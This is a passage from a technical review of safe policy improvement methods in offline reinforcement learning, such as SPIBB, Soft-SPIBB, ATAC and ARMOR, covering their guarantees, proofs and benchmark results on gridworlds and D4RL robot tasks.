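Two reviewers pointed out that the algorithm has no guarantee of safety or performance, and a third asked whether it could be arbitrarily worse than the exact solution. The example shows that only the range of possible returns limits the loss. If the baseline is worth between 0 and $2m$, with a nominal value of $m$, and the alternative is worth exactly $m+1$, the algorithm still reports a gain of 1, but the possible loss is $m-1$.

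The reported improvement is still useful as an upper limit. Every model in $\tilde\Xi$ is also in $\Xi$, and the worst case over fewer models is never more severe. If the algorithm reports an improvement of 0, no policy has a positive guaranteed improvement, and the company can stop looking for one. A positive number doesn't show whether such a policy exists. The algorithm reports 1 in both the two-state problem and the example above, while the exact answers are 1 and 0, respectively.

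It can also miss a guaranteed gain. A robust MDP with a rectangular set always has a deterministic solution, so the algorithm does not need to randomise. In the earlier coin-flip problem, if the estimate of $p$ is 0.6, it keeps the risky option and takes the reward of 3. It reports a gain of 0.6, but the guaranteed gain is 0 because the second choice may never come up, whereas the coin flip guarantees 0.5.

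A company that wants a guarantee can use the algorithm to propose a policy and then check that policy over the full set $\Xi$. The accept-or-reject test is one such check, but it brings back the excessive caution that the objective was meant to avoid. In the easy cases described earlier, where the two policies share few or no uncertain actions, the company can instead compute the worst-case difference exactly.

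### Penalising actions with little data

Petrik and colleagues describe another approximation that needs only an ordinary MDP. It keeps the nominal transition probabilities and lowers the reward of each action according to its error:

$$\hat r(x,a)=r(x,a)-\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,e(x,a).$$

The company finds the best policy for these reduced rewards. It adopts this policy only if the policy's reduced return is higher than the baseline's best return over $\Xi$. Otherwise, it keeps the baseline.

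The size of the penalty comes from the largest harm an error could do. An error can move a probability of $e/2$ from one next state to another, and the values of two states can differ by at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying these gives $eR_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is discounted by $\gamma$ because the harm arrives one step later. If $\Xi$ contains the true model, a policy's reduced return is therefore never higher than its true return.

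This method is more cautious than a robust MDP because its penalty is calculated as if the best and worst imaginable states could always be reached. In the earlier example, a page leads to three others worth 10, 6 and 1. With $e=0.4$, nature could lower the expected value of the next page by 1.8. If $\gamma=0.9$ and $R_{\max}=1$, the penalty allows for a fall of 4, as if the error could send visitors from a page worth 10 to one worth −10.

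The penalties are also large compared with the rewards. With the same $\gamma$ and $R_{\max}$, the penalty is $9e$. In the 36-state example, 1,000 samples of an action give $e=0.26$ and a penalty of 2.3, more than the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. Petrik and colleagues prove identical bounds for this method and the robust MDP, so the bounds don't reflect how differently cautious the two methods are. In their experiments, though, the reward-adjusted policy could be extremely conservative.

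Later researchers kept the penalty but stopped using the size that theory prescribes. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that subtracts $\kappa/\sqrt{N(x,a)}$ from the reward, where the analyst picks $\kappa$. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, tuned $\kappa$ on a 25-state grid and got the best results at 0.003. For that grid, the count-based formula with 95 per cent confidence would give a $\kappa$ of about 134, roughly 45,000 times as large. At 0.002 the penalty had almost no effect, and at 0.004 the policy stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. A company with only logs could not try policies out to find such a narrow range.

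### The grid and battery experiments

Petrik and colleagues compare four methods on the website grid: solving the nominal model, the reward penalty, the robust MDP with its accept-or-reject test, and their approximate algorithm. The grid has 12 columns for a visitor's progress and 3 rows for satisfaction. The reward depends only on the column. It rises to 3, falls to −3 by the ninth column, and is 3, 4 and 5 in the last three. Attempts to move a visitor along the site fail 90 per cent of the time in the first row, where every visitor starts, and 20 or 30 per cent of the time in the other two. After a failure, the visitor lands in a random column.

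There is therefore a reason to raise satisfaction before trying to move visitors along. The baseline ignores satisfaction, which leaves much room for improvement.

The results appear only as curves, each averaged over 40 runs, for datasets of up to 3,000 samples. Petrik and colleagues report that their algorithm reliably beat the baseline and had its largest advantage over the other methods when samples were scarce. The policy that was best in the nominal model could be much worse than the baseline, especially with few samples.

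These results are encouraging, but they don't test the first justification for the algorithm. The data came from a uniformly random policy, so in each state the baseline's action had no more samples on average than the others. The 3,000 samples average about 21 for each of the 144 state-action pairs. With 21 samples, the count-based bound at 95 per cent confidence is 1.78, where 2 means that nothing is known. Some pairs would have had more samples, but the algorithm must have treated many very uncertain baseline transitions as exact.

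An average over 40 runs also cannot establish safety, because a safety guarantee must hold for the one policy that the company deploys. A method could beat the baseline on average and still fall well below it in a few runs.

The second experiment is the battery problem, with 1,000 to 5,500 samples and only 5 runs. Petrik and colleagues created a baseline by solving a version of the problem with the ten price levels merged into three. Their algorithm did best in most cases. The differences look tiny, since the chart's vertical axis runs from −0.20 to 0.15 and is labelled in per cent.

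One reviewer asked why the algorithm should be better than an ordinary robust MDP without the accept-or-reject test, since neither has a guarantee. The published paper addresses this only for the battery, where that kind of robust MDP performed about as well as the nominal model.

It is odd to treat the baseline's transitions as known in the battery problem. Another reviewer noticed that this sounded as if the company's action controlled the price. Price movements do not depend on what the company does with its battery, so they are equally uncertain after every action. But the algorithm treats them as known when the company follows the baseline, and assumes the worst movement when it does anything else. This puts every departure from the baseline at a disadvantage. That bias may help when data are scarce, but it doesn't measure how uncertain the comparison is.

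### Copying the baseline

Scholl and colleagues sort methods for safe policy improvement into two groups. Some lower the estimated value of uncertain actions, as the reward penalty does. Others keep the estimates unchanged and restrict which policies the company may choose.

The best-known restriction is SPIBB, the method from Laroche and colleagues that copies the baseline for any state-action pair with too few samples. They begin with a different objective from baseline regret:

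$$\max_{\pi}\ \rho(\pi,\hat P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho(\pi,\xi)\ge\rho(\pi_B,\xi)-\zeta\ \text{ for every }\xi\in\Xi.$$

The company picks the policy with the highest nominal return among those whose worst-case baseline regret is at most $\zeta$. Allowing a loss of up to $\zeta$ lets the company take a small risk for a large gain. In the earlier problem, the baseline returns 5 in both models and the alternative returns 4 or 20. Baseline regret rules out switching to the alternative, but setting $\zeta=1$ permits it.

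Checking the constraint exactly would mean solving the hard comparison problem for every candidate policy. Laroche and colleagues avoid this by restricting the policy in a way that is easy to enforce. For a chosen threshold $N_\wedge$, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate $\hat P$ and the rewards from the logs, and list every state-action pair with fewer than $N_\wedge$ samples.
2. Start with some policy that meets the restriction, such as the baseline, and compute the value of each action in $\hat P$ if the company follows that policy afterwards.
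3. In each state, give every listed action the same probability as in the baseline. Give all of the remaining probability to the unlisted action with the highest value.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the policy stops changing.

This takes about as long as solving an ordinary MDP. Laroche and colleagues prove that it finds the best policy in $\hat P$ among those that obey the restriction.

The performance-difference identity helps explain why copying works. The baseline's average advantage over itself is zero, so we can rewrite the identity as

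$$\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_x d_{\pi,\xi}(x)\sum_a\bigl[\pi(a\mid x)-\pi_B(a\mid x)\bigr]\,Q_\xi(x,a),$$

where $Q_\xi(x,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ once in state $x$ and then following the baseline. If the new policy copies the baseline's probability for an action, the bracket is zero and that action's value drops out. Only actions with enough samples remain in the sum.

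An action's value still depends on what happens later, possibly in states with little data. The proof deals with this by treating each run of copied actions as a single long step. The new policy takes these actions exactly as the baseline did, so the logs contain direct evidence of how such runs end, and the proof doesn't require an accurate estimate of every transition along the way. This argument works only if the data came from the baseline.

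With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy loses no more than

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2|X|\,|A|\,2^{|X|}}{\delta}}-\bigl[\rho(\pi,\hat P)-\rho(\pi_B,\hat P)\bigr]$$

relative to the baseline, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a return. The second term is the improvement in the nominal model. If it exceeds the first term, $\zeta$ is negative and the company has a guaranteed gain.

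Rare pairs don't affect the first term, unlike in the bound for the nominal model's best policy, because the company chooses $N_\wedge$. But a high threshold also leaves fewer pairs where the policy can change.

### One state by hand

Laroche and colleagues also propose a variant, which we can call capped SPIBB, that lets the company reduce the probability of a rarely sampled action but never raise it. Their example has one state with four actions, and the first and last have too few samples.

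| Action | Estimated value | Enough samples? | Baseline | SPIBB | Capped SPIBB |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Estimated average | | | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Average if action 1 is really worth 10 | | | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

SPIBB fixes the probabilities of actions 1 and 4. The remaining 0.7 goes to action 3, the better of the two well-sampled actions. Action 4 has the highest estimate, but that estimate comes from too few samples to justify choosing it more often.

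Capped SPIBB also drops action 1 because that action's estimated value is so low. This raises the estimated average from 3.0 to 3.2, but the estimate for action 1 may be low by chance. If action 1 is really worth 10, the capped policy averages 3.2, which is below the baseline's 3.5, while ordinary SPIBB averages 3.9. The capped version therefore has no safety guarantee.

The threshold depends only on the number of samples, not on the size of the improvement. In the earlier example, 47 samples were enough to establish that an action worth between 6 and 10 was better than a baseline worth 4. With a threshold of 100, SPIBB would still keep the baseline. With 100 samples of each action, it would also switch to an action whose estimated value was only 0.01 higher, although the data could not show which was better.

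### The case against the 2016 algorithm

Laroche and colleagues left the approximate baseline-regret algorithm out of their benchmarks for three reasons. It assumes the baseline's transitions are free of error, it is too slow to run as many times as a thorough safety test requires, and restoring its guarantee requires a conservative test that failed every time in their experiments.

The first objection is strongest when the baseline randomises. If the baseline gives every action a positive probability, as all the baselines in their experiments did, the obvious extension of the algorithm sets every error to zero, and the company is back to maximising the return in the nominal model. But Petrik and colleagues defined the algorithm for deterministic baselines, so the objection doesn't apply to the problems the algorithm was designed for.

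These benchmarks leave out the algorithm, so we also can't tell from them whether SPIBB is better. Both methods find the certain gain in the two-state problem if the logs contain enough samples of the first state. In the example where the algorithm may lose 4, SPIBB keeps the baseline if the baseline's action has fewer samples than the threshold.

### How SPIBB performed

The first benchmark is a 5 by 5 grid with four actions. The agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. It moves in the intended direction 75 per cent of the time, backwards 5 per cent, and to each side 10 per cent. With $\gamma=0.95$, the baseline has a return of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets of each size and recorded the average result and the average over the worst 1 per cent of runs. The second measure is much more relevant to a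 cautious company.

Maximising the return in the nominal model beat the baseline on average, but it sometimes produced catastrophic policies, even with very large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that the logs contained only one or two examples of them, and a lucky example was enough to mislead the search. Tuned reward penalties did very well on average, but their worst runs on small datasets were below the baseline. Robust MDPs did worst of all. Their policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where the model was most accurate, and never went to the goal. (Laroche and colleagues report the last two methods without their accept-or-reject tests, which would have kept the baseline every time.)

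SPIBB did at least as well as the baseline even in its worst runs, except for slight losses when the threshold was low and only 10 trajectories were recorded. With a threshold of 20, it was safe throughout and nearly optimal on large datasets. The capped version did even better, although it has no guarantee. This is likely because the baseline was better than random, so the actions it seldom took tended to be bad, and dropping them usually helped.

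That advantage disappeared when the data came from a uniformly random policy, and ordinary SPIBB did slightly better than the capped version. Neither was completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and at most 20 trajectories. Both still clearly beat the other methods, although the proof doesn't cover such data.

A second benchmark used randomly generated problems with 50 states and varied the quality of the baseline. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the two SPIBB methods were safe in the worst runs. When it was poor, the nominal model and the reward penalty were also safe and gave better results. SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets in this case because it copied the poor baseline.

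The theorem guaranteed none of this safety. For the 5 by 5 grid with a threshold of 20 and 95 per cent confidence, the first term of the bound is 128. All returns in that grid lie between 0 and 1, so any policy satisfies the bound.

### Limiting how much the policy may change

A fixed threshold treats a pair with 19 samples very differently from one with 20. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes replaced it with a budget in a 2019 method called Soft-SPIBB. The new policy may change any probability, as long as in every state

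$$\sum_a e(x,a)\,\bigl|\pi(a\mid x)-\pi_B(a\mid x)\bigr|\le\epsilon.$$

Changing the probability of a poorly sampled action uses more of the budget. In the four-action example, suppose the errors are 0.5 for actions 1 and 4 and 0.1 for actions 2 and 3, and the budget is $\epsilon=0.1$. Moving all of action 2's probability to action 3 uses $0.4\times0.1+0.4\times0.1=0.08$. The best use of the remaining 0.02 is to move 0.033 of probability from action 1 to action 3. The estimated average is then 3.07, between the results for SPIBB and its capped version.

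Nadjahi and colleagues claimed that Soft-SPIBB was provably safe. Their argument assumed a limit on how fast uncertainty can grow from one step to the next. After any action, the average error at the next step must be less than $1/\gamma$ times the current error. Scholl and colleagues show that this assumption fails in very simple problems. Suppose an action leads to four states with equal probability and the logs contain 100 samples of it. If each of those states has 25 samples and only one action, the error at the next step is twice the current error, because error falls with the square root of the count. With $\gamma=0.95$, the assumption allows a factor of only 1.05.

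Two equally likely next states are enough to violate the assumption whenever the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0.71. Scholl and colleagues also searched the randomly generated problems used in the original experiments. For $\gamma$ above 0.6, they found no baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption everywhere. This invalidates the proof, but it doesn't show that the algorithm produces bad policies. In their experiments, the algorithm was safer than either of the original SPIBB methods.

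### Repairing the guarantee

Scholl and colleagues' repair adds a second condition. In every state, the new policy must look at least as good as the baseline according to a direct estimate of $Q$, which the analyst gets by averaging the returns that followed each action in the logs. With this condition, the rewritten identity gives a short proof. Split each $Q(x,a)$ into its estimate and the error in that estimate:

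- The estimated part of the sum is at least zero in every state, because of the new condition.
- The error part can lower the sum by at most $\epsilon G_{\max}$ in any state, because of the budget. Here $G_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the discounted reward total in a single run.

Adding up over time limits the loss to $\epsilon G_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The error function for this proof is

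$$e_Q(x,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N(x,a)}\log\frac{2|X|\,|A|}{\delta}},$$

which lacks the troublesome factor $2^{|X|}$, because the analyst estimates one number for each pair instead of a whole distribution over next states. The proof requires the observed returns for each pair to be independent. Returns from repeated visits in one long log overlap, so they don't strictly meet this requirement.

Scholl and colleagues tested how useful the guarantees are in the Wet Chicken problem, where a boat earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall but returns to the start if it goes over. There are 25 positions and 5 actions. The baseline scores 29.5, the best policy scores 43.1, and choosing actions at random scores 20.7. They allowed a loss of 8 relative to the baseline, so the guaranteed score is at least 21.5, only 0.8 more than choosing at random.

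Ordinary SPIBB needs a threshold of about 2.07 million samples per state-action pair to meet even this standard with 95 per cent confidence. (Scholl and colleagues print 1,832,114, which is the result for 5 per cent confidence.) The baseline takes each of its less favoured actions 4 per cent of the time, so the boat would have to visit a single position about 52 million times before one such action reached the threshold. Scholl and colleagues therefore left SPIBB out of the test.

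The repaired soft method can start changing the policy much earlier. With the same permitted loss and confidence, it can move 10 per cent of the probability from one action to another once each has about 6,800 samples, and all of it once each has about 680,000. The table shows the average score in the worst 1 per cent of 10,000 runs. The second version of the soft method uses a tighter error bound that accounts for how much the observed returns vary.

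| Steps in the log | Repaired soft method | With the variance-based bound | Variance penalty | Guaranteed score for the variance penalty |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The variance penalty, an older method called DUIPI, estimates the variance of every action's value and prefers actions whose value is high after subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation. With 500,000 steps, it gives the best policy and the only impressive guarantee. But that guarantee is approximate, because it ignores correlations between errors in different states and assumes that the values are normally distributed. Scholl and colleagues had to modify the method because it sometimes chose actions that had never appeared in the data.

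All the guarantees held in every run, which suggests that they are looser than they need to be. When Scholl and colleagues tuned the methods for performance, disregarding the guarantees, methods that penalised uncertain values generally did better on average, while those that restricted the policy did better in the worst runs. The best method in the SPIBB family, which has no guarantee, was a soft version of the capped rule that counts only increases in probability against the budget.

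### When nobody has written down the baseline

SPIBB copies the baseline's probabilities, so the company needs to know them. If its current policy consists of staff habits, the company must estimate them from its logs. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) addresses this case. The obvious estimate of $\pi_B(a\mid x)$ is the share of visits to $x$ in which staff took action $a$.

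These estimates are most accurate for situations that staff faced many times. If a situation came up only five times, an action that staff take 10 per cent of the time has a 59 per cent chance of never appearing. Its estimated probability is then zero, so a policy that copies the estimate never takes it. By the rewritten identity, if the ℓ1 distance between the estimated and true baseline is at most $\eta$ in every state, copying the estimate everywhere changes the return by at most $\eta V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The company has to add this amount to the loss it already permits.

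If staff also relied on unrecorded information, the company faces the confounding problem from the hesitant customers as well, and a better estimate of the baseline won't solve it.

### What more recent work changes

Later research has made more progress on reducing the amount of data needed than on the objective. The rewriting by Wienhöft and colleagues and the pooling of samples in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* both let SPIBB depart from the baseline with less data, but SPIBB's guarantee can still permit large losses.

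The most relevant recent advance for the approximate baseline-regret algorithm is in checking policies. A company with only a few unknown parameters could use this fast algorithm to propose a policy, then check it with the slower, cell-based comparison from *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Unlike the accept-or-reject test, this check would always compare the policy and the baseline under the same model.

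The methods differ in their guarantees and in how much computation and what data they need. All the guarantees assume that the logs describe the environment in which the company will use the new policy.

| Method | Guarantee relative to the baseline | Computation | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate baseline regret | None without a separate check | One robust MDP | Many samples of the baseline's actions, and some of the alternatives |
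| Worst-case return with accept-or-reject test | Safe if $\Xi$ contains the true model | One robust MDP and the baseline's best return | Enough to separate the two policies' ranges of return |
| Reward penalty with the same test | Safe if $\Xi$ contains the true model | One ordinary MDP and the baseline's best return | At least as much as the robust MDP |
| Hand-tuned reward penalty | None | One ordinary MDP | Good average results on small logs, if well tuned |
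| SPIBB | Loss of at most $\zeta$, with probability $1-\delta$ | About the same as an ordinary MDP | Logs from the baseline; about 2.07 million samples per pair for a weak guarantee in Wet Chicken |
| Capped SPIBB | None | About the same as an ordinary MDP | Thresholds of 7 to 20 samples worked in benchmarks |
| Soft-SPIBB | None, since the proof fails | An ordinary MDP with a budget calculation in each state | Good results in benchmarks with small logs |
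| Repaired soft method | Loss of at most $\epsilon G_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, with probability $1-\delta$ | The same, with one more condition in each state | Independent returns from the baseline; hundreds of thousands of steps for a clear gain in Wet Chicken |
| Variance penalty (DUIPI) | Approximate, and dependent on a normal distribution | An ordinary MDP plus a variance calculation | About 500,000 steps for a clear gain in Wet Chicken |

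## Approximate methods with neural networks

Counting samples doesn't help when states almost never repeat. A walking robot's joint angles and speeds differ slightly at every step, so nearly every count would be 0 or 1. Researchers use neural networks for such problems. These are functions with many adjustable weights, and they tend to give similar outputs for similar states.

Neural network methods for baseline regret train two components against each other. The learner adjusts the policy to do better than the baseline. The adversary, which plays the role of nature, adjusts a value function or a model to make the policy look as bad as possible compared with the baseline while still fitting the logs. Both are trained through many gradient steps, each of which slightly changes the network weights.

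### An adversary that estimates values

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm of this kind called ATAC. Its baseline is the policy that collected the data. Its adversary is a "critic", a network $f(x,a)$ that estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $x$ and then following the learner's policy $\pi$. Two averages over the logged states and actions matter:

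$$\mathcal L(\pi,f)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(x,\pi)-f(x,a)\bigr],\qquad \mathcal E(\pi,f)=\mathbb E\Bigl[\bigl(f(x,a)-r(x,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_y f(y,\pi)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $y$ is the next state, and $f(x,\pi)$ is the average of $f$ over the actions $\pi$ might take in $x$. $\mathcal L$ is the estimated advantage of the learner's actions over the logged ones. $\mathcal E$ measures inconsistency with the data, because an action's value should equal its reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The critic minimises $\mathcal L+\beta\mathcal E$ and the learner maximises $\mathcal L$. The pessimism setting $\beta$ is zero or more, and a larger value ties the critic more closely to the data, which makes the learner less cautious.

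The method relies on a second form of the performance-difference identity. The earlier form averaged over the states that the new policy visits. This one averages over the states in the logs:

$$\rho(\pi)-\rho(\pi_B)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\bigl[Q_\pi(x,\pi)-Q_\pi(x,a)\bigr],$$

where $Q_\pi$ is the true value function of the new policy. Since $Q_\pi$ has no inconsistency, the critic could always choose it, and any other choice that lowers $\mathcal L+\beta\mathcal E$ must lower $\mathcal L$ too. The learner's score is therefore never above the true improvement (multiplied by $1-\gamma$). If the learner copies the baseline, its score is 0 for every critic, so the best score is at least 0 and the resulting policy is safe for every $\beta$. This assumes unlimited data, a critic that can represent $Q_\pi$, and a baseline that is among the learner's candidates.

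Absolute pessimism doesn't have this property. Suppose there is a single state, the logs contain only action A, and the critic can give each action any value from 0 to 1. With $\beta=0$, the rewards don't affect the critic. If the learner takes action B with probability $b$, a relative critic gives B the value 0 and A the value 1, so the score is $-b$ and the learner goes back to A. An absolute critic gives both actions the value 0, so every policy scores the same and the learner could settle on any of them. Cheng and colleagues point out that relative pessimism with $\beta=0$ amounts to imitation, which gives the company a safe setting to start from.

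With finite data, the policy may fall below the baseline by an amount that shrinks as the dataset grows. Part of this possible loss is proportional to $\beta$ divided by the number of samples, because random noise makes even the true value function look slightly inconsistent, and a large $\beta$ penalises the critic heavily for choosing it. By a second theorem, the learner can also compete with any policy whose states and actions the data cover well, but only if $\beta$ grows at the right rate with the size of the dataset. The safety guarantee is much less sensitive to $\beta$ than the size of the improvement is.

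### How ATAC performed

Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC on 24 datasets from D4RL, a public benchmark of simulated robots. They also built a version that differed only in using absolute pessimism. The table shows the median score of the final policy over ten runs, where 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "replay" data were collected during that policy's training.

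| Dataset | Policy that collected the data | ATAC | Absolute pessimism |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper, replay | 14.9 | 102.5 | 102.1 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.2 | 85.6 | 94.8 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 |
| Door-opening hand, expert | 100.5 | 99.3 | 48.3 |
| Pen-turning hand, human | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 |

ATAC scored higher than the absolute version on 17 datasets, lower on 5 and the same on 2. The largest differences were on datasets that contained expert behaviour. On several of those, the absolute version scored well below the policy that collected the data, even though Cheng and colleagues chose the best $\beta$ for each version.

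They chose $\beta$ separately for every dataset by trying ten values in the simulator, which a company with only logs can't do. The values they picked for ATAC ranged from 0 to 64. They also varied $\beta$ on the hopper tasks, where ATAC beat the data-collecting policy at almost every setting except very large ones. In one task it did so for $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10, while absolute pessimism worked only in a narrow range. These hopper results use the best of nine checkpoints from each run, so they are more favourable than the final policies' results would be.

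The final policy had a lower median score than the policy that collected the data on 10 of the 24 datasets. On two of these, both with expert data, the difference was small. The other eight used human demonstrations or data derived from them, and there the final policy often scored far lower. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the people's actions depended on more than the current state. If so, no policy available to the learner could reproduce them, and the safety proof doesn't apply.

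### An adversary that changes the model

ATAC can compare the learner only with the policy that collected the data, because it takes both its states and the baseline's actions from the logs. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, remove this restriction with an algorithm called ARMOR, whose adversary is a model $M$ that predicts next states and rewards. Its objective is the guaranteed improvement over a different uncertainty set:

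$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \min_{M\in\mathcal M_\alpha}\bigl(\rho(\pi,M)-\rho(\pi_B,M)\bigr).$$

$\Pi$ is the set of policies that the learner can represent. The set $\mathcal M_\alpha$ contains every model in a chosen class $\mathcal M$ that fits the logs almost as well as the best one:

$$\mathcal M_\alpha=\Bigl\{M\in\mathcal M:\ \mathcal E_D(M)-\min_{M'\in\mathcal M}\mathcal E_D(M')\le\alpha\Bigr\},$$

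$$\mathcal E_D(M)=\sum_{(x,a,r,y)\in D}\left[-\log P_M(y\mid x,a)+\frac{(R_M(x,a)-r)^2}{V_{\max}^2}\right].$$

The misfit $\mathcal E_D(M)$ is large if the model gives low probability to what happened or predicts the wrong rewards. Suppose an action succeeded in 40 of 100 trials and $\alpha=3$. If the model fits everything else as well as possible, the action's success probability can be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.52. But $\alpha$ limits the total misfit, so the adversary can't shift the probabilities for every well-observed action that far at once, as it could with a rectangular set. Actions that never appear in the logs add nothing to the misfit, so the adversary can change the model's predictions for them as much as the model class allows.

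The earlier two-line safety proof also works for this set, and Bhardwaj and colleagues state the result as a theorem with three conditions. The true model must belong to $\mathcal M$, the baseline must belong to $\Pi$ and be defined in every state, and $\alpha$ must be at least $c\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)$, where $c$ is a constant and $|\mathcal M|$ is the number of models in the class. The new policy is then safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. The theorem doesn't require the logs to contain any of the baseline's actions, and it sets no upper limit on $\alpha$.

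Their other theorem concerns how good the policy is. It needs the first condition and sets $\alpha$ equal to $c\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)$. For any comparison policy $\pi^\dagger$ in $\Pi$, the shortfall $\rho(\pi^\dagger,P^\star)-\rho(\hat\pi,P^\star)$ is then at most a constant times

$$\left(\sqrt{\mathfrak C(\pi^\dagger)}+\sqrt{\mathfrak C(\pi_B)}\right)\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{n}},$$

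where $n$ is the number of logged transitions. The coverage coefficient $\mathfrak C(\pi)$ shows how much larger a model's average squared error can be on the states and actions that $\pi$ visits than on the logged ones. It is 1 for the policy that collected the data. If $\pi$ goes where there are no data, it can be infinite, and the bound is then useless. As in the earlier bound for a finite list of states, poor data about the baseline make the result worse even if the data about the best policy are good.

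### Copying the baseline where there are no data

A row of five cells illustrates the difference between the two theorems. The agent starts in the middle and moves left or right. The leftmost cell gives a reward of 0.1 and the rightmost gives 1. The logs come from a policy that always goes left, while the baseline always goes right.

An ordinary cautious method would go left, because that is the only route with evidence of a reward. ARMOR's adversary can choose any model that agrees with the logs about the left side, including one in which the right side gives a reward of 1. In that model, going left gets 0.9 less reward than the baseline (ignoring discounting), and going left only some of the time reduces the reward proportionally. The learner can avoid doing worse than the baseline only by copying it, and in this example the baseline is also the best policy.

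The safety theorem covers this case. The other theorem is not useful here, since a model can be perfect on the left and completely wrong on the right, which makes $\mathfrak C(\pi_B)$ infinite. The learner hasn't discovered that the right side is better, because the logs would be the same if the rightmost cell were worth nothing. In that case, the learner would still go right and give up a guaranteed 0.1.

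Bhardwaj and colleagues also identify policies that this objective can never improve. If the baseline is optimal in at least one model in $\mathcal M_\alpha$, no policy can beat it in that model, so the guaranteed improvement is 0. The nominal model is always in the set, so a company that has already adopted that model's best policy can't use the same logs to justify switching to another, even if the policy looked good only by luck, like the rarely shown offer in the first example.

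The same applies to policies that maximise the worst-case return or minimise regret against the optimum. It also applies to ARMOR's own output, so running the method a second time brings no further improvement. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the baseline defines the goal and is more than a setting to tune.

### ARMOR in practice

The program that Bhardwaj and colleagues trained solves a relaxed version of this game. Instead of requiring the model to stay inside $\mathcal M_\alpha$, it adds a penalty for misfit. It also uses a critic, as ATAC does, because computing returns exactly in a neural-network model would be too slow. After fitting the model to the logs for 100,000 steps, the program repeats three operations:

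1. Run both the learner's policy and the baseline in the model, starting from logged states, and store the states and actions that they reach.
2. Change the model and the critic to lower $\mathcal L+\beta(\mathcal E+\lambda\mathcal E_D)$. Here $\mathcal L$ compares the learner's action with the baseline's in the logged and stored states, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the misfit.
3. Change the policy to raise $\mathcal L$, with a learning rate 1,000 times smaller, so that the adversary has time to respond.

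The baseline can be any policy, because the method only uses the actions it would take in given states. If $\lambda=0$, the model doesn't have to fit the logs, and the learner's best response is to imitate the baseline. With this setting, ARMOR scored within one point of a policy trained only to imitate in a test with expert data.

Bhardwaj and colleagues first compared ARMOR with other algorithms on 21 D4RL datasets, using a copy of the data-collecting policy as the baseline. ARMOR's average score was higher than ATAC's published median on 9 datasets and lower on 12. It scored 101.4 to ATAC's 85.6 on the medium hopper data, but 112.2 to ATAC's 136.2 on the expert pen data. Changing the model rather than only the critic therefore did not generally raise scores, and ARMOR's main advantage is that users can choose the baseline freely.

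A second test used that freedom by making the baseline a copy of an expert while the data came from weaker policies or human demonstrations, so the baseline often took actions that the logs lacked. ARMOR was no worse than the baseline on all 14 datasets and clearly better on 5. "No worse" meant only that the confidence intervals overlapped, which is a lenient standard because noisy results widen the intervals and make overlap more likely. Still, on 12 of the datasets the baseline was better than the policy ARMOR learned without it, so staying close to the baseline helped.

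They also tried two very weak baselines with ten values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1,000. The table shows some of the average scores for a baseline that copied random behaviour.

| Dataset | Baseline | $\beta=0.01$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=10$ | $\beta=200$ | $\beta=1{,}000$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper, medium | 1.2 | 1.3 | 9.6 | 34.8 | 40.8 | 28.9 |
| Hopper, replay | 1.2 | 1.3 | 13.3 | 57.6 | 34.4 | 32.9 |
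| Walker, medium | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 17.4 | 12.4 | 20.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

Across both baselines and six datasets, only 2 of the 120 averages were below the baseline, the worse by 0.6 points. However, a baseline this weak is easy to match. The improvement varied greatly with $\beta$, and the best value differed between datasets.

The choice of baseline also affected the results. On the medium hopper data, ARMOR scored at most 40.8 with the random baseline, but 101.4 when it started from a copy of the policy that had collected the data. Part of the difference may come from how the training started, but the difference also fits the theorem, in which a poorly covered baseline makes the result worse.

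### When the adversary misses the worst model

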